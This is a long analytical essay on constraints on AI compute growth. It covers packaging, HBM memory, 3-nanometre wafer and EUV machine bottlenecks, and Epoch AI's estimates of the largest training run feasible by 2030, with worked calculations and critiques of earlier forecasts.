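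The 23-gigawatt figure assumes average rather than maximum power use, so it is not a strict upper bound. De Vries-Gao tested utilisation of up to 75% and a PUE of up to 1.3 for the systems made in 2023 and 2024. Applying both upper values to his 2025 total would raise it to 29 gigawatts. At full power and his original PUE, the same machines would need about 35 gigawatts. The factors he named that could lower the result include weaker demand, poor Blackwell yields and a lack of electricity for new data centres.

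Later estimates are lower. Epoch AI's figures imply that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need 24 to 30 gigawatts at full power, which would make de Vries-Gao's equivalent figure of 35 gigawatts about 20–50% too high. He may have predicted the right level too early, since Gartner's forecast for AI servers in 2026 works out to an average of 20 gigawatts, or about 23 with cooling.

Epoch AI's figures imply that TSMC had packaging capacity for about 350,000 wafers in 2024, slightly more than De Vries-Gao assumed, and that capacity grew 1.8-fold in 2025. His packaging estimates therefore do not explain the excess. Most of it probably comes from the step that adds TSMC's other customers, which assumes that their chips have the same rated power per packaging wafer as Nvidia's and AMD's. This adds 2.9 gigawatts. But Epoch AI's sales data put all the AI chips sold by the end of 2024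 at only about 5 gigawatts. If Nvidia's and AMD's chips accounted for 3.8 gigawatts of that, all other chips accounted for little more than 1 gigawatt. De Vries-Gao noted that he could not assess these other chips accurately, because companies such as Google had not disclosed their dimensions or power use.

His count of Nvidia chips is more plausible, though perhaps a little high. He counts 4.1 million Hoppers by the end of 2024, while Nvidia reported shipping 4 million outside China through October 2025. Both figures can be right if China received many Hoppers. It was buying about 350,000 H20s a quarter in late 2024.

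### Which stage was tightest in 2025

De Vries-Gao assumed that packaging was the bottleneck, as TSMC's statements suggested. In 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) had used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Epoch AI concluded that packaging and memory had been the main limits on production.

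To estimate demand, the researchers converted each company's chip sales into wafers and memory. They added chips and parts that Nvidia and AMD held in stock, since those had used factory capacity without appearing in sales. Supply required a different method for each stage. For packaging, they drew a straight line between the year-end capacities. For memory, they used Micron's estimates that the HBM market was worth $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. For logic, they divided TSMC's revenue by the price of a wafer and then allowed for its 90% share of the market. In the fourth quarter of 2025, for example, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers:

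$8.01 billion ÷ $20,000 per wafer ≈ 400,000 wafers

400,000 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 445,000 wafers worldwide

The researchers also shifted each supply figure in time to match the chips of 2025. They assumed factories make logic dies 16 weeks before a chip ships and package them 8 weeks before. After these shifts, the supply for 2025 was 3.2 to 3.5 million logic wafers, $31.6 billion of memory and 580,000 to 625,000 packaging wafers.

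Many of these inputs are uncertain, so the researchers used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. They gave each uncertain input a triangular distribution, with a minimum, a maximum and a most likely value. For each run, they calculated the shares, and they reported the median and the range that contained 90% of the results. They drew every input independently, so if some errors tend to occur together, for instance because several inputs rely on the same analysts, the true uncertainty is wider than the reported range.

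A fuller version of the study, published in May 2026, lowered the shares slightly, to about 87% of packaging, 90% of memory and 10% of logic. It also shortened the lag for logic dies to 10 weeks, because TSMC records revenue when it ships a wafer rather than when it starts making one.

These shares translate directly into ceilings. If the four designers used 90% of the memory, then using all of it would have let them make at most 11% more chips of the same kinds (1 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.11). Packaging would have allowed 15% more, and logic wafers would have allowed ten times as many. Memory was thus the tightest stage for the year as a whole, but its margin over packaging is too small to be certain. The quarterly figures show a clearer change:

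| Quarter | Share of packaging used | Most extra chips | Share of HBM used | Most extra chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 2% | 64% | 56% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 1% | 85% | 18% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 19% | 97% | 3% |

Packaging shortages eased because TSMC expanded capacity quickly, but memory became scarcer as Nvidia moved to chips that carry more of it. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new American export controls closed that market. Some of the rise in the four designers' share of HBM therefore reflects the loss of Chinese buyers.

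Epoch AI measures packaging by TSMC's capacity but HBM by suppliers' sales. AI companies buy almost all HBM, so their share of sales would be close to 100% even if the memory factories had spare capacity. SK Hynix and Micron had sold out for the year, which is better evidence of a shortage. The fourth-quarter estimate also depends heavily on how much of Nvidia's inventory the researchers assign to that quarter.

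### Memory and 3-nanometre wafers in 2026

The memory shortage soon spread beyond AI. The production lines that make HBM also make ordinary DRAM, the working memory of phones, PCs and servers, as Jishnu and Ansari (2026) explain in an analysis for S&P Global. When manufacturers moved capacity to HBM, they had less for other products. The market research firms IDC (2025) and TrendForce (2026) both reported this shift away from consumer electronics, IDC in December 2025 and TrendForce in January, when it was continuing.

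Evertiq's *DRAMpocalypse* (2026) reports that TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise 90–95% in the first quarter of 2026, up from an earlier forecast of 55–60%. TrendForce expected a further rise of 58–63% in the second quarter, according to EMSNow's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26*. If both forecasts were right, prices roughly tripled in six months.

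HBM uses up factory capacity quickly. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, estimate that it needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, and that the next generation, HBM4, could need nearly four times as much. They also give figures that imply total HBM demand of about 4.3 billion gigabytes in 2026. With suppliers sold out, demand should be at least as large as supply, so this can serve as a rough ceiling. Comparing it with packaging capacity for the same year, after the eight-week shift, gives:

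Packaging: 965,000 wafers × 14 × 0.95 ≈ 12.8 million B300s

Memory: 4.3 billion GB ÷ 288 GB × 0.95 ≈ 14 million B300s

The difference is smaller than the likely error in either figure, so we can't tell from this arithmetic which stage is tighter. There appears to be little slack in 2026, since the packaging ceiling equals about 32 million H100-equivalents and sales would reach 33 million if they grew 2.5-fold from 2025. Nvidia's new Rubin chip should add some room by providing more computing power per package, and other companies can do some of the packaging.

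Chiam and colleagues think the packaging shortage is easing and that 3-nanometre logic wafers have become one of the biggest constraints, followed closely by memory. Nvidia made Blackwell on an older process but is moving to 3 nanometres with Rubin. Amazon is making the same move with Trainium3, and Google began its move in 2025. All three now compete with phone and PC makers for these wafers. Chiam and colleagues expect AI, including the processors and network chips in AI servers, to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

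By the same calculation, AI companies could get about 1.7 times as many of these wafers in 2026 if they displaced every other customer, but only 1.16 times as many in 2027. The corresponding figure for all advanced logic in 2025 was about ten times. That figure also covers 5-nanometre wafers, so the comparison is not exact, but AI companies' room to take wafers from other products is clearly shrinking.

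This helps to explain why, as Smith and colleagues report, IDC regards die supply as the current limit. Epoch AI's finding that AI used only a tenth of advanced logic capacity doesn't necessarily contradict that view, because it concerns 2025, while IDC was advising on forecasts for later years. Even in 2025, TSMC's other customers were using most of the capacity, so AI companies could get more only by taking their place.

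The main bottleneck moved from packaging in late 2024 and early 2025 to memory later in 2025. By 2026, both memory and 3-nanometre wafers were scarce. A forecast that extended the 2024 packaging limit to later years would have been based on the wrong bottleneck within about a year.

### Lithography machines

New factories can relieve any of these shortages, but advanced logic and memory factories both need EUV machines. In a March 2026 interview, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis argued that ASML's output of these machines would become the main limit on AI by 2028 or 2029. He based this forecast on the wafers needed to make enough Rubin chips for 1 gigawatt of data-centre capacity: about 55,000 at 3 nanometres, 6,000 at 5 nanometres and 170,000 for memory.

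A 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, once for each of its finest layers:

55,000 wafers × 20 passes = 1.1 million passes

The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. Patel assumes that a machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

75 × 0.90 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 passes a year

2 million ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4 machines per gigawatt

He rounds this to 3.5. Chip manufacturers already have 250 to 300 EUV machines. ASML can make about 70 a year, and Patel expects this to rise to 80 in 2027 and around 100 by 2030, which would bring the world total to about 700:

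700 machines ÷ 3.5 ≈ 200 gigawatts of new AI capacity a year

This upper bound assumes that every EUV machine in the world makes chips for AI, leaving none for phones or PCs. Some very ambitious plans fit within it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has spoken of adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about a quarter of the machines. RAND's projection of 327 gigawatts by 2030 requires roughly 140 gigawatts of new capacity in the final year, by the reconstruction given earlier, which would take about 70% of them.

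Patel's estimate leaves out two factors with opposite effects. Machines delivered during 2030 can make few of that year's chips, and counting only the 600 or so in place by the end of 2029 lowers the bound to about 170 gigawatts. Patel also deliberately ignores improvements in the machines' speed, although he notes that their capabilities have more than doubled over time. If the average machine became 20% faster, the bound would return to about 200 gigawatts.

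The forecast of ASML's output is also uncertain. According to SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030*, the company once planned to be able to make 90 EUV machines a year by 2025, but by Patel's figures it could make only about 70 in 2026. A ceiling based on the earlier plan would have been too high. Patel thinks ASML and its suppliers could expand faster but haven't tried to because they don't expect as much demand as AI companies describe.

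### How a limit loosens

Higher prices can move existing capacity to AI fairly quickly. Epoch AI calls logic wafers a "softer constraint" in 2024 and 2025 because designers of AI chips could outbid other buyers without waiting for new factories. How much this helps depends on how many wafers the other buyers have. Chiam and colleagues calculate that giving AI a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers intended for smartphones in 2026 would let TSMC make about 700,000 more Rubins or 1.5 million more of Google's TPUv7s. 700,000 chips is about 5% of the 2026 packaging ceiling. The extra chips would also need memory and packaging.

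Patel says TSMC prefers to supply wafers to makers of ordinary processors before makers of AI chips, rather than simply selling to the highest bidder. The AI chip market is growing faster, but he says TSMC considers sales of ordinary processors more stable.

Each bit of DRAM capacity taken from consumer devices yields less than one bit of HBM, because HBM needs three to four times the wafer area per bit. According to Chiam and colleagues, a 25% fall in consumer device shipments would free DRAM equal to nearly 80% of 2026 HBM demand, measured in bits. Converting that capacity would increase HBM supply by only 20–27%. Chiam and colleagues expect a smaller fall in shipments, of 10–15%, and think memory makers have already planned for it.

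High prices for ordinary DRAM can limit the supply of HBM to AI companies. Ordinary DRAM became so expensive that its profit margins approached or passed those on HBM, which suppliers had sold under earlier contracts. Manufacturers therefore had less reason to convert more production lines to HBM in 2026. Chiam and colleagues expect that buyers will have to offer more for HBM when they negotiate 2027 prices.

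Paying early mainly affects which company gets the chips. Nvidia secured much of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity by placing large orders before Google and Amazon did. Patel says customers win capacity with orders they can't cancel and sometimes with deposits. When Google later asked for more, he says, TSMC replied that it might manage 5–10% more in 2026. In the longer run, early orders also help increase total supply, because they give suppliers a reason to build more capacity.

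Packaging has been the quickest stage to expand. At the midpoints of the analysts' estimates, TSMC's packaging capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025. Amkor and other outside companies can do some of the work, and Intel offers an alternative process. Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) write in *Measured from the feed*, a study of AI video generation, that more packaging and memory would require new plants with lead times of several years. That fits memory better than packaging. TSMC now limits its packaging investment to match its supply of logic wafers, according to Chiam and colleagues, so its published plans understate how much packaging it could add.

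Logic and memory factories take longer because their owners first need more cleanroom space, the dust-free halls that hold the machines. Patel and TSMC both estimate that construction takes two to three years, compared with less than a year for a data centre and as little as eight months for some of Amazon's. Meanwhile, TSMC is running its 3-nanometre lines above their nominal capacity and moving some production steps to other plants. Chiam and colleagues still expect TSMC to fall short of demand for two years from March 2026.

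Money alone can't shorten these times by much. A gigawatt of AI capacity costs about $50 billion, and the EUV machines needed to make its chips cost only about $1.2 billion, so AI companies could easily afford more of them. Some customers have reportedly offered to finance new production lines at SK Hynix and the EUV machines for them. But a factory begun in early 2026 would add little output before 2028, and Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

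## From world chip supply to the largest possible training run

Knowing how many AI chips the world can make is not enough to work out the largest model that anyone could train. Many companies share the chips, and each of them uses some for other work. A forecaster therefore has to add two factors to the earlier formula for training compute:

largest training run = world stock of chips × one developer's share × part used for training × peak speed × utilisation × training time

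The stock depends on how many years of production the forecaster pools, and the peak speed depends on the number format.

In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated all of these in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, the study from which RAND took its growth rate. The study examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year, which would lead to a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, or 10,000 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.

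### How Epoch AI reached 100 million chips

Epoch AI started from plans for packaging and memory, which it considered the most constrained stages of production. TSMC planned to expand its packaging capacity by 60% a year through 2026, and its recent expansions had ranged from 30% to 100% a year. SK Hynix expected demand for high-bandwidth memory to grow by 60% a year. Epoch AI therefore assumed that chip production would grow by between 30% and 100% a year. It also assumed that new chips would become 44% faster each year.

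To estimate one developer's share of the world's AI chips, the researchers looked at who had them at the beginning of 2024. They estimated that Google had the most, with 400,000 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents out of a world total of 1.5 to 3.5 million, or about 33%.

The part used for training comes from a theoretical argument. Developers should spend about as much compute on running their models as on training them. If training compute quadruples every year, a developer in 2030 needs one unit of compute to run the models of 2029 and has four units to train new ones:

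4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 80%

Multiplying 33% by 80% gives 26% of the world's chips for the largest run, with a range of 16% to 40%.

Epoch AI ran a simulation over ranges of inputs, but a single calculation with middling values comes close to the same result. Suppose that manufacturers sell 2 million H100s in 2024, the top of the forecasts that the researchers cite, and that the world already has 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Chip numbers grow by 60% a year, and the training run starts in mid-2030:

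Growth in computing power sold: 1.60 × 1.44 ≈ 2.3-fold a year

Sold from 2024 to 2029: 2 + 4.6 + 10.6 + 24.5 + 56.4 + 129.9 ≈ 228 million

Sold in the first half of 2030: about 119 million

World stock: 2.5 + 228 + 119 ≈ 350 million

One developer's training chips: 350 million × 0.33 × 0.80 ≈ 92 million

An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, which the researchers expect developers to use by 2030. At 40% utilisation for 130 days (11.2 million seconds), the run comes to:

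92 million × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 11.2 million ≈ 8.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP

Epoch AI's central estimates are 100 million H100-equivalents and 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which imply a run of about 130 days. The same calculation with chip numbers growing by 70% a year gives 123 million H100-equivalents, so the published figure lies between the two results. The 80% interval runs from 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents, or from 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

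The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows how far the result moves.

| Assumption | Value above | Alternative | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in chip numbers | 60% a year | 30% to 100% | 3.2 × 10²⁹ to 2.4 × 10³⁰ |
| Training time | 130 days | 2 to 9 months | 3.9 × 10²⁹ to 1.7 × 10³⁰ |
| Share of world stock used for the run | 26% | 16% to 40% | 5.0 × 10²⁹ to 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
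| Utilisation | 40% | 30% to 50% | 6.2 × 10²⁹ to 1.0 × 10³⁰ |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit | 4.1 × 10²⁹ |
| Chips pooled | All years | Last 12 months only | 4.7 × 10²⁹ |

Growth in chip numbers matters most, followed closely by training time. Old chips matter little because sales grow so fast that the last two years of production supply 81% of the stock's computing power.

The study uses the figure of 100 million H100-equivalents in two different ways. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 16 million of them for six months, which the researchers round up to 20 million. If one developer can get 20% of world production, the world has to make 100 million. In the central projection, a single developer has 100 million for training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, pairs the 100 million chips available for one run with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, although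 that many chips could do more than four times as much computation.

Neither figure is an upper bound, because both start from expected growth. The study's closest estimate to a bound is that the largest run could use between 1 × 10³⁰ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP if TSMC used all its capacity at 5 nanometres and below for AI chips until 2030. This estimate still depends on the researchers' projection that leading-edge wafer production will grow by 5% to 20% a year.

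In the main estimate, AI chips get about a fifth of these wafers. That is enough for moderate growth in chip production but not for the fastest growth rates. The 2 million H100s of 2024 took about 71,000 wafers. If the number of chips doubled every year and their size stayed the same, they would take 4.6 million wafers in 2030, when TSMC would be making between 2.9 and 6.6 million in total. Annual doubling to 2030 would therefore require phone and PC makers to give up most of their wafers, or TSMC to add capacity much faster.

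### Power, data and latency

To estimate the power that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need, Epoch AI scaled up Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model trained on 16,000 H100s that needed about 27 megawatts. The larger run would take 5,000 times the compute. But the researchers expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long:

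27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 GW

They round this to 6 gigawatts. A single campus might have 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, enough for 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A developer could also spread a run over several sites. The researchers expect American data centres to have about 90 gigawatts of capacity in 2030, with 60 going to other computing. The largest AI developer could use 26% of the remaining 30 gigawatts, or about 8 gigawatts, for one run. Allowing for uncertainty, they put the range at 2 to 45 gigawatts, enough for 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Links between the sites should be fast enough for 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP or more, so electricity would probably run short before bandwidth did.

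The limit on data comes from a rule of thumb known as Chinchilla scaling, by which developers get the best results for their compute with about 20 tokens of training data per parameter. (A token is a word or part of one.) Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The indexed web has about 500 trillion tokens of text, which would suit a model with 25 trillion parameters:

6 × 25 trillion × 500 trillion = 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP

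Web text alone would therefore not be enough for a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP training run under this rule. The researchers estimated that developers would have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens if they added images and video, reused data, and discarded poor material. Compute rises with the square of the number of tokens because the model grows along with its data, so this 50-fold range in data becomes a range of about 2,500-fold in compute. The estimate leaves out text that AI models generate for training, which could loosen the limit, though producing it might take as much compute as the training itself.

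Latency is the delay before a chip can use the results from another chip. A model processes its data in batches, and it has to finish one batch before starting the next. Within each batch, the data pass through the model's layers in order. More chips can't shorten this sequence. In one of Epoch AI's examples, a model with 700 trillion parameters and about 900 layers trains on 233 million batches, and each layer adds at least 120 microseconds:

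900 × 233 million × 120 microseconds ≈ 25 million seconds, or about 290 days

That run would use 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. After allowing for slower links between servers and for larger batches, the researchers estimate the limit at 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² FLOP.

| Limit | Largest run in 2030, in FLOP (80% interval) |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power at several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
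| Chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

### Combining uncertain limits

A developer can choose between one site and several, so the higher of the two power limits applies. The run must also stay within the limits on chips, data and latency, so the lowest of the four limits determines its maximum size. Taking the smallest of the four central estimates overstates that maximum.

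Suppose there are only two limits (the numbers are invented). Chips will allow either 3 or 15 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with equal probability, and power will allow either 1 or 5 × 10²⁹. The expected limits are 9 for chips and 3 for power. If the two are independent, there are four equally likely outcomes:

Chips 3, power 1: largest run 1

Chips 3, power 5: largest run 3

Chips 15, power 1: largest run 1

Chips 15, power 5: largest run 5

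The average is 2.5, below the 3 we would expect from power alone. Power is usually the tighter limit, but in the second outcome chips are scarcer and reduce the result from 5 to 3. No other outcome offsets this reduction, because a generous supply of chips can't make up for a lack of power. The reduction is greater when the two limits are closer together. If chips also allowed either 1 or 5, the average would fall to 2.

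The result also depends on whether the limits are correlated. In the first example, the average would be 3, with no loss, if plentiful chips always came with plentiful power, and 2 if they always came with scarce power. Epoch AI assumed a correlation of 0.5 between growth in chip production and growth in American data-centre power, reasoning that investors who pay for one will also pay for the other.

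Its correlations between training length and growth in chips or power also look wrong. The researchers reason that developers would train for longer if chips or power were scarce, so these correlations should be negative, but they list them as positive. If the simulation uses the listed signs, its ranges for chips and power are wider than they should be.

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will likely be feasible by 2030, and that power will probably be the tightest limit, followed by chips. "Likely" seems a little strong. The middle of the power range is 2 × 10²⁹ on a logarithmic scale, so if the distribution is roughly symmetrical, there is about an even chance of having enough power for such a run. The other limits can only lower that chance. The conclusion makes more sense given that Epoch AI deliberately left out any growth in the power supply beyond what utilities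 and independent analysts were forecasting.

### The leading machine of 2030

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* approaches the same question from the largest machines instead of world supply. In March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, a hardware cost of about $7 billion and a power requirement of about 300 megawatts. The researchers extended the growth of recent years to June 2030:

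| | Growth per year | Colossus, March 2025 | Leading machine, June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.6-fold | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Hardware cost | 1.9-fold | $7 billion | $200 billion |
| Power | 2.0-fold | 300 MW | 9 GW |
| 16-bit FLOP/s | 2.5-fold | 2 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²² |

The data centre would cost roughly another $90 billion. If the machine trained one model for 130 days in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, the run would use about 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's projection of 2 × 10²⁹. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies built these machines largely to train bigger models, so both projections extend much the same trend.

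The two ends of the earlier range for the machine's share of world chip production, 1% to 27%, come from:

Low production: 2 million × 1.3⁵ ≈ 7.4 million chips a year, and 2 ÷ 7.4 ≈ 27%

High production: 4.5 million × 2⁵ = 144 million chips a year, and 2 ÷ 144 ≈ 1.4%

Compounding the two growth rates for five years produces an 8.6-fold difference, and the different starting points multiply it by another 2.25. The higher starting point combines two years of production, adding the 500,000 or so H100s of 2023 to a high estimate of 4 million for 2024. Starting from 4 million would raise the low end of the range only from 1.4% to 1.6%.

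This wide range covers only uncertainty about production, because it assumes a machine with 2 million chips. The researchers' 90% interval for growth in the number of chips per machine is 1.5-fold to 1.8-fold a year, which would give 1.7 to 4.4 million chips. A machine with 4.4 million chips would take 59% of a year's output if production grew slowly. That share would be much harder to obtain than 27%, though a company could spread its purchases over two or three years.

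The researchers expected electricity to be the main obstacle. As of early 2025, nobody had publicly reported an existing campus of more than 1 gigawatt, and 9 gigawatts is about the output of nine nuclear reactors. They thought companies might respond by training across several sites, which would make a company's total computing power matter more than the size of its largest machine.

### From 10,000-fold to 100,000-fold

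Governments have mostly learned of these results from the international safety reports. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) contained the two figures that Bengio and colleagues repeat in the 2026 edition, along with the conclusion that chip supply is unlikely to hold back training before 2030 if investment continues.

Current growth implies a 10,000-fold increase over GPT-4, to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and Epoch AI's study supports this conclusion. Chip production might allow a 100,000-fold increase, to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. That is within the study's 80% interval for chips but about twice its central estimate of 45,000 times GPT-4, so it is better read as a high scenario than as a best guess. It also leaves out electricity, which would allow 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP only at the top of its estimated range.

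### The 2024 assumptions at mid-course

Epoch AI expected TSMC to have packaging capacity for 33,000 to 35,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024. TSMC's planned growth of 60% a year would raise that to about 54,000 at the end of 2025 and 87,000 at the end of 2026. The midpoints of the analysts' figures given earlier are 70,000 and 100,000, so capacity grows at the planned rate over the two years, but from a slightly higher starting point.

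A packaging wafer holds only about half as many Blackwells as Hoppers, so the number of chips didn't necessarily grow as fast as packaging capacity. If Nvidia had switched completely from Hopper to Blackwell in 2025, while packaging capacity grew 1.8-fold, it would have made 13% fewer chips from its share of the wafers, but their total computing power would have grown 2.2-fold. The actual switch was more gradual, but The Decoder reported that by January 2026 the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than 10%.

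The same switch suggests that the study may count some growth twice. The researchers multiplied growth in the number of dies of a fixed size by a 44% annual gain in speed per chip, but part of that gain comes from putting more silicon into each chip, which uses up packaging capacity. A packaging wafer of Blackwells provides only about 22% more computing power than a wafer of H100s, although Blackwell arrived roughly two years later. Rubin should improve on that. Using Dean's estimate that speed for a given area of silicon grows 1.35-fold a year would lower the earlier result for 2030 by about a quarter.

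Total computing power has nevertheless grown faster than the study's inputs imply. The calculation above gives a world stock of about 9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but companies had sold about 20 million by then. Most of the gap comes from the starting point, which counts 2 million H100s for 2024 and leaves out other chips. Total sales that year were 4.9 million H100-equivalents. Sales also grew 2.7-fold in 2025, not 2.3-fold. If they grow 2.3-fold a year from their 2025 level, the stock will reach about 1 billion H100-equivalents by mid-2030, nearly three times the 350 million calculated above.

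The assumptions about allocation have erred in the other direction. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But owning chips is different from using them to develop AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their computing power from cloud companies, which also serve other customers. Google owned about a quarter of the world's total, but Epoch AI thinks Google DeepMind used less than half of Google's share.

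OpenAI, probably the largest user among developers, had about 11% of the computing power in operation by Epoch AI's estimates, a third of the share that the 2024 study assumed. Since inference took about half of its compute in 2025, at most 50% was available for training, compared with the assumed 80%:

Assumed in 2024: 33% × 80% ≈ 26%

OpenAI in 2025: 11% × 50% ≈ 5.5%

Applying the lower percentage to the higher stock for 2030 gives 55 million H100-equivalents and a run of about 4.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is a little over half of the original central estimate but more than twice the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needed to stay on trend. However, this estimate assumes that the developer stops all its experiments for 130 days. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take about 40% of the developer's research compute, a large share for a company that used most of its research compute for experiments in 2024.

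The leading developers' share of the world's computing power may well rise. In an example from Epoch AI, the top two developers start with 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples. They reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. Their growth would then have to slow to roughly the rate of world supply, unless world supply grew faster. On these numbers, a ceiling based on world production could matter more around 2030 than it does now.

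The power limit estimated in 2024 already looks too low. It allows the largest developer about 10 gigawatts in 2030, a third of the 30 gigawatts expected to be available for AI in the United States. OpenAI expects to have at least 10 gigawatts in 2027, and Epoch AI cites outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts each for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026. Some of this capacity may arrive late.

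The largest machines are also ahead of the projection. The extrapolation in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives 500,000 H100-equivalents and 300,000 chips for the leading machine in June 2026. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's campus in Indiana had about 500,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, half a year early. It uses Trainium2 chips, each about two-thirds as fast as an H100, so it must have around 760,000 of them. That is about 2.5 times the projected number of chips, so the projection was much less accurate for chip numbers than for computing power.

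### Why developers may train below the ceiling

Serving customers requires the same chips as training. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion, and Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU has risen by about 30% this year. A developer that moves a large share of its chips from serving customers to training for four months gives up the revenue those chips would have earned. The 80% assumption came from a model of how developers should divide their compute over time, which doesn't account for such sudden growth in demand.

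The 2024 study leaves the objection about cost unanswered. Epoch AI estimated that the hardware for a three-month run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost about $200 billion, or half that if the run lasted twice as long. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that the technical feasibility of such a run is not evidence that developers will pay for it. It adds that wages make up more than half of world output, so the reward for automating work could be enormous.

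The $200 billion is the price of a machine that will outlast the run. If the chips last five years, three months of training uses up 5% of their life, or about $10 billion worth, and the developer can use them for inference afterwards. Raising the money up front is the harder problem. Companies are already spending close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers have taken up most of the existing supply, quadrupling their compute every year would require total spending to more than double annually. It considers this possible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

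Developers may also prefer shorter runs. In the earlier table, cutting the training time from nine months to two lowers the ceiling from 1.7 × 10³⁰ to 3.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP with the same chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that if the longest runs keep getting 1.4 times longer each year, they will last 16 months in 2030, longer than is worthwhile when hardware and methods improve quickly. A company that wants to release a new model every few months has even less reason to train for that long.

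Past behaviour suggests that developers usually train models with far less compute than their largest machines could provide. Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned machines had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed. If that ratio held in 2030, the projected machine with 2 million chips would train a model with about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of what it could do in 130 days. But training Grok 4 would have occupied all of Colossus for about 73 days at 16-bit precision, so xAI probably used much more than a tenth of the machine.

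Developers or governments might also choose to halt large runs, for instance because they doubt the next model would be safe. A pause affects the size of the largest run on a given date but not the number of chips, as long as companies keep buying them. If the world's chip stock grows 2.3-fold a year and a developer keeps its share, then after a six-month pause it could do a training run about 1.5 times as large as the one it postponed.

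## Limits predicted between 2018 and 2023 and what followed

Researchers predicted an end to the rapid growth of training compute long before 2024, and most of the dates they gave have passed. To score a prediction, we have to check whether growth slowed and, if so, whether the limit they named was the cause.

### The 3.4-month doubling

The debate began with OpenAI's 2018 blog post *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, usually known as "AI and Compute". It compared well-known AI systems from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing program. Over that period, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months, or roughly tenfold a year. Before 2012 it had doubled about every two years. Some later calculations use a doubling time of 3.5 months because the post originally gave that figure, as recorded in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute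 used in training for headline AI results* (2018).

OpenAI thought that the trend could last "several more years". It expected cost and physics to stop it eventually, but noted that the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. It concluded that absolute limits "remain far away". But spending that grows tenfold a year would go from a few million dollars to $1 trillion in only five or six years, unless computing got much cheaper.

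### How long developers could pay

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked when the trend would become unaffordable. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including earlier experiments. Allowing for cheaper computing, he calculated that the cost of the largest run would grow tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He assumed that a company could spend at most $20 billion on one run, about the annual research budget of Amazon or Google, and that the US government could spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP:

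Companies: $20 billion ÷ $10 million = 2,000-fold growth, which takes 3.7 to 4.6 years

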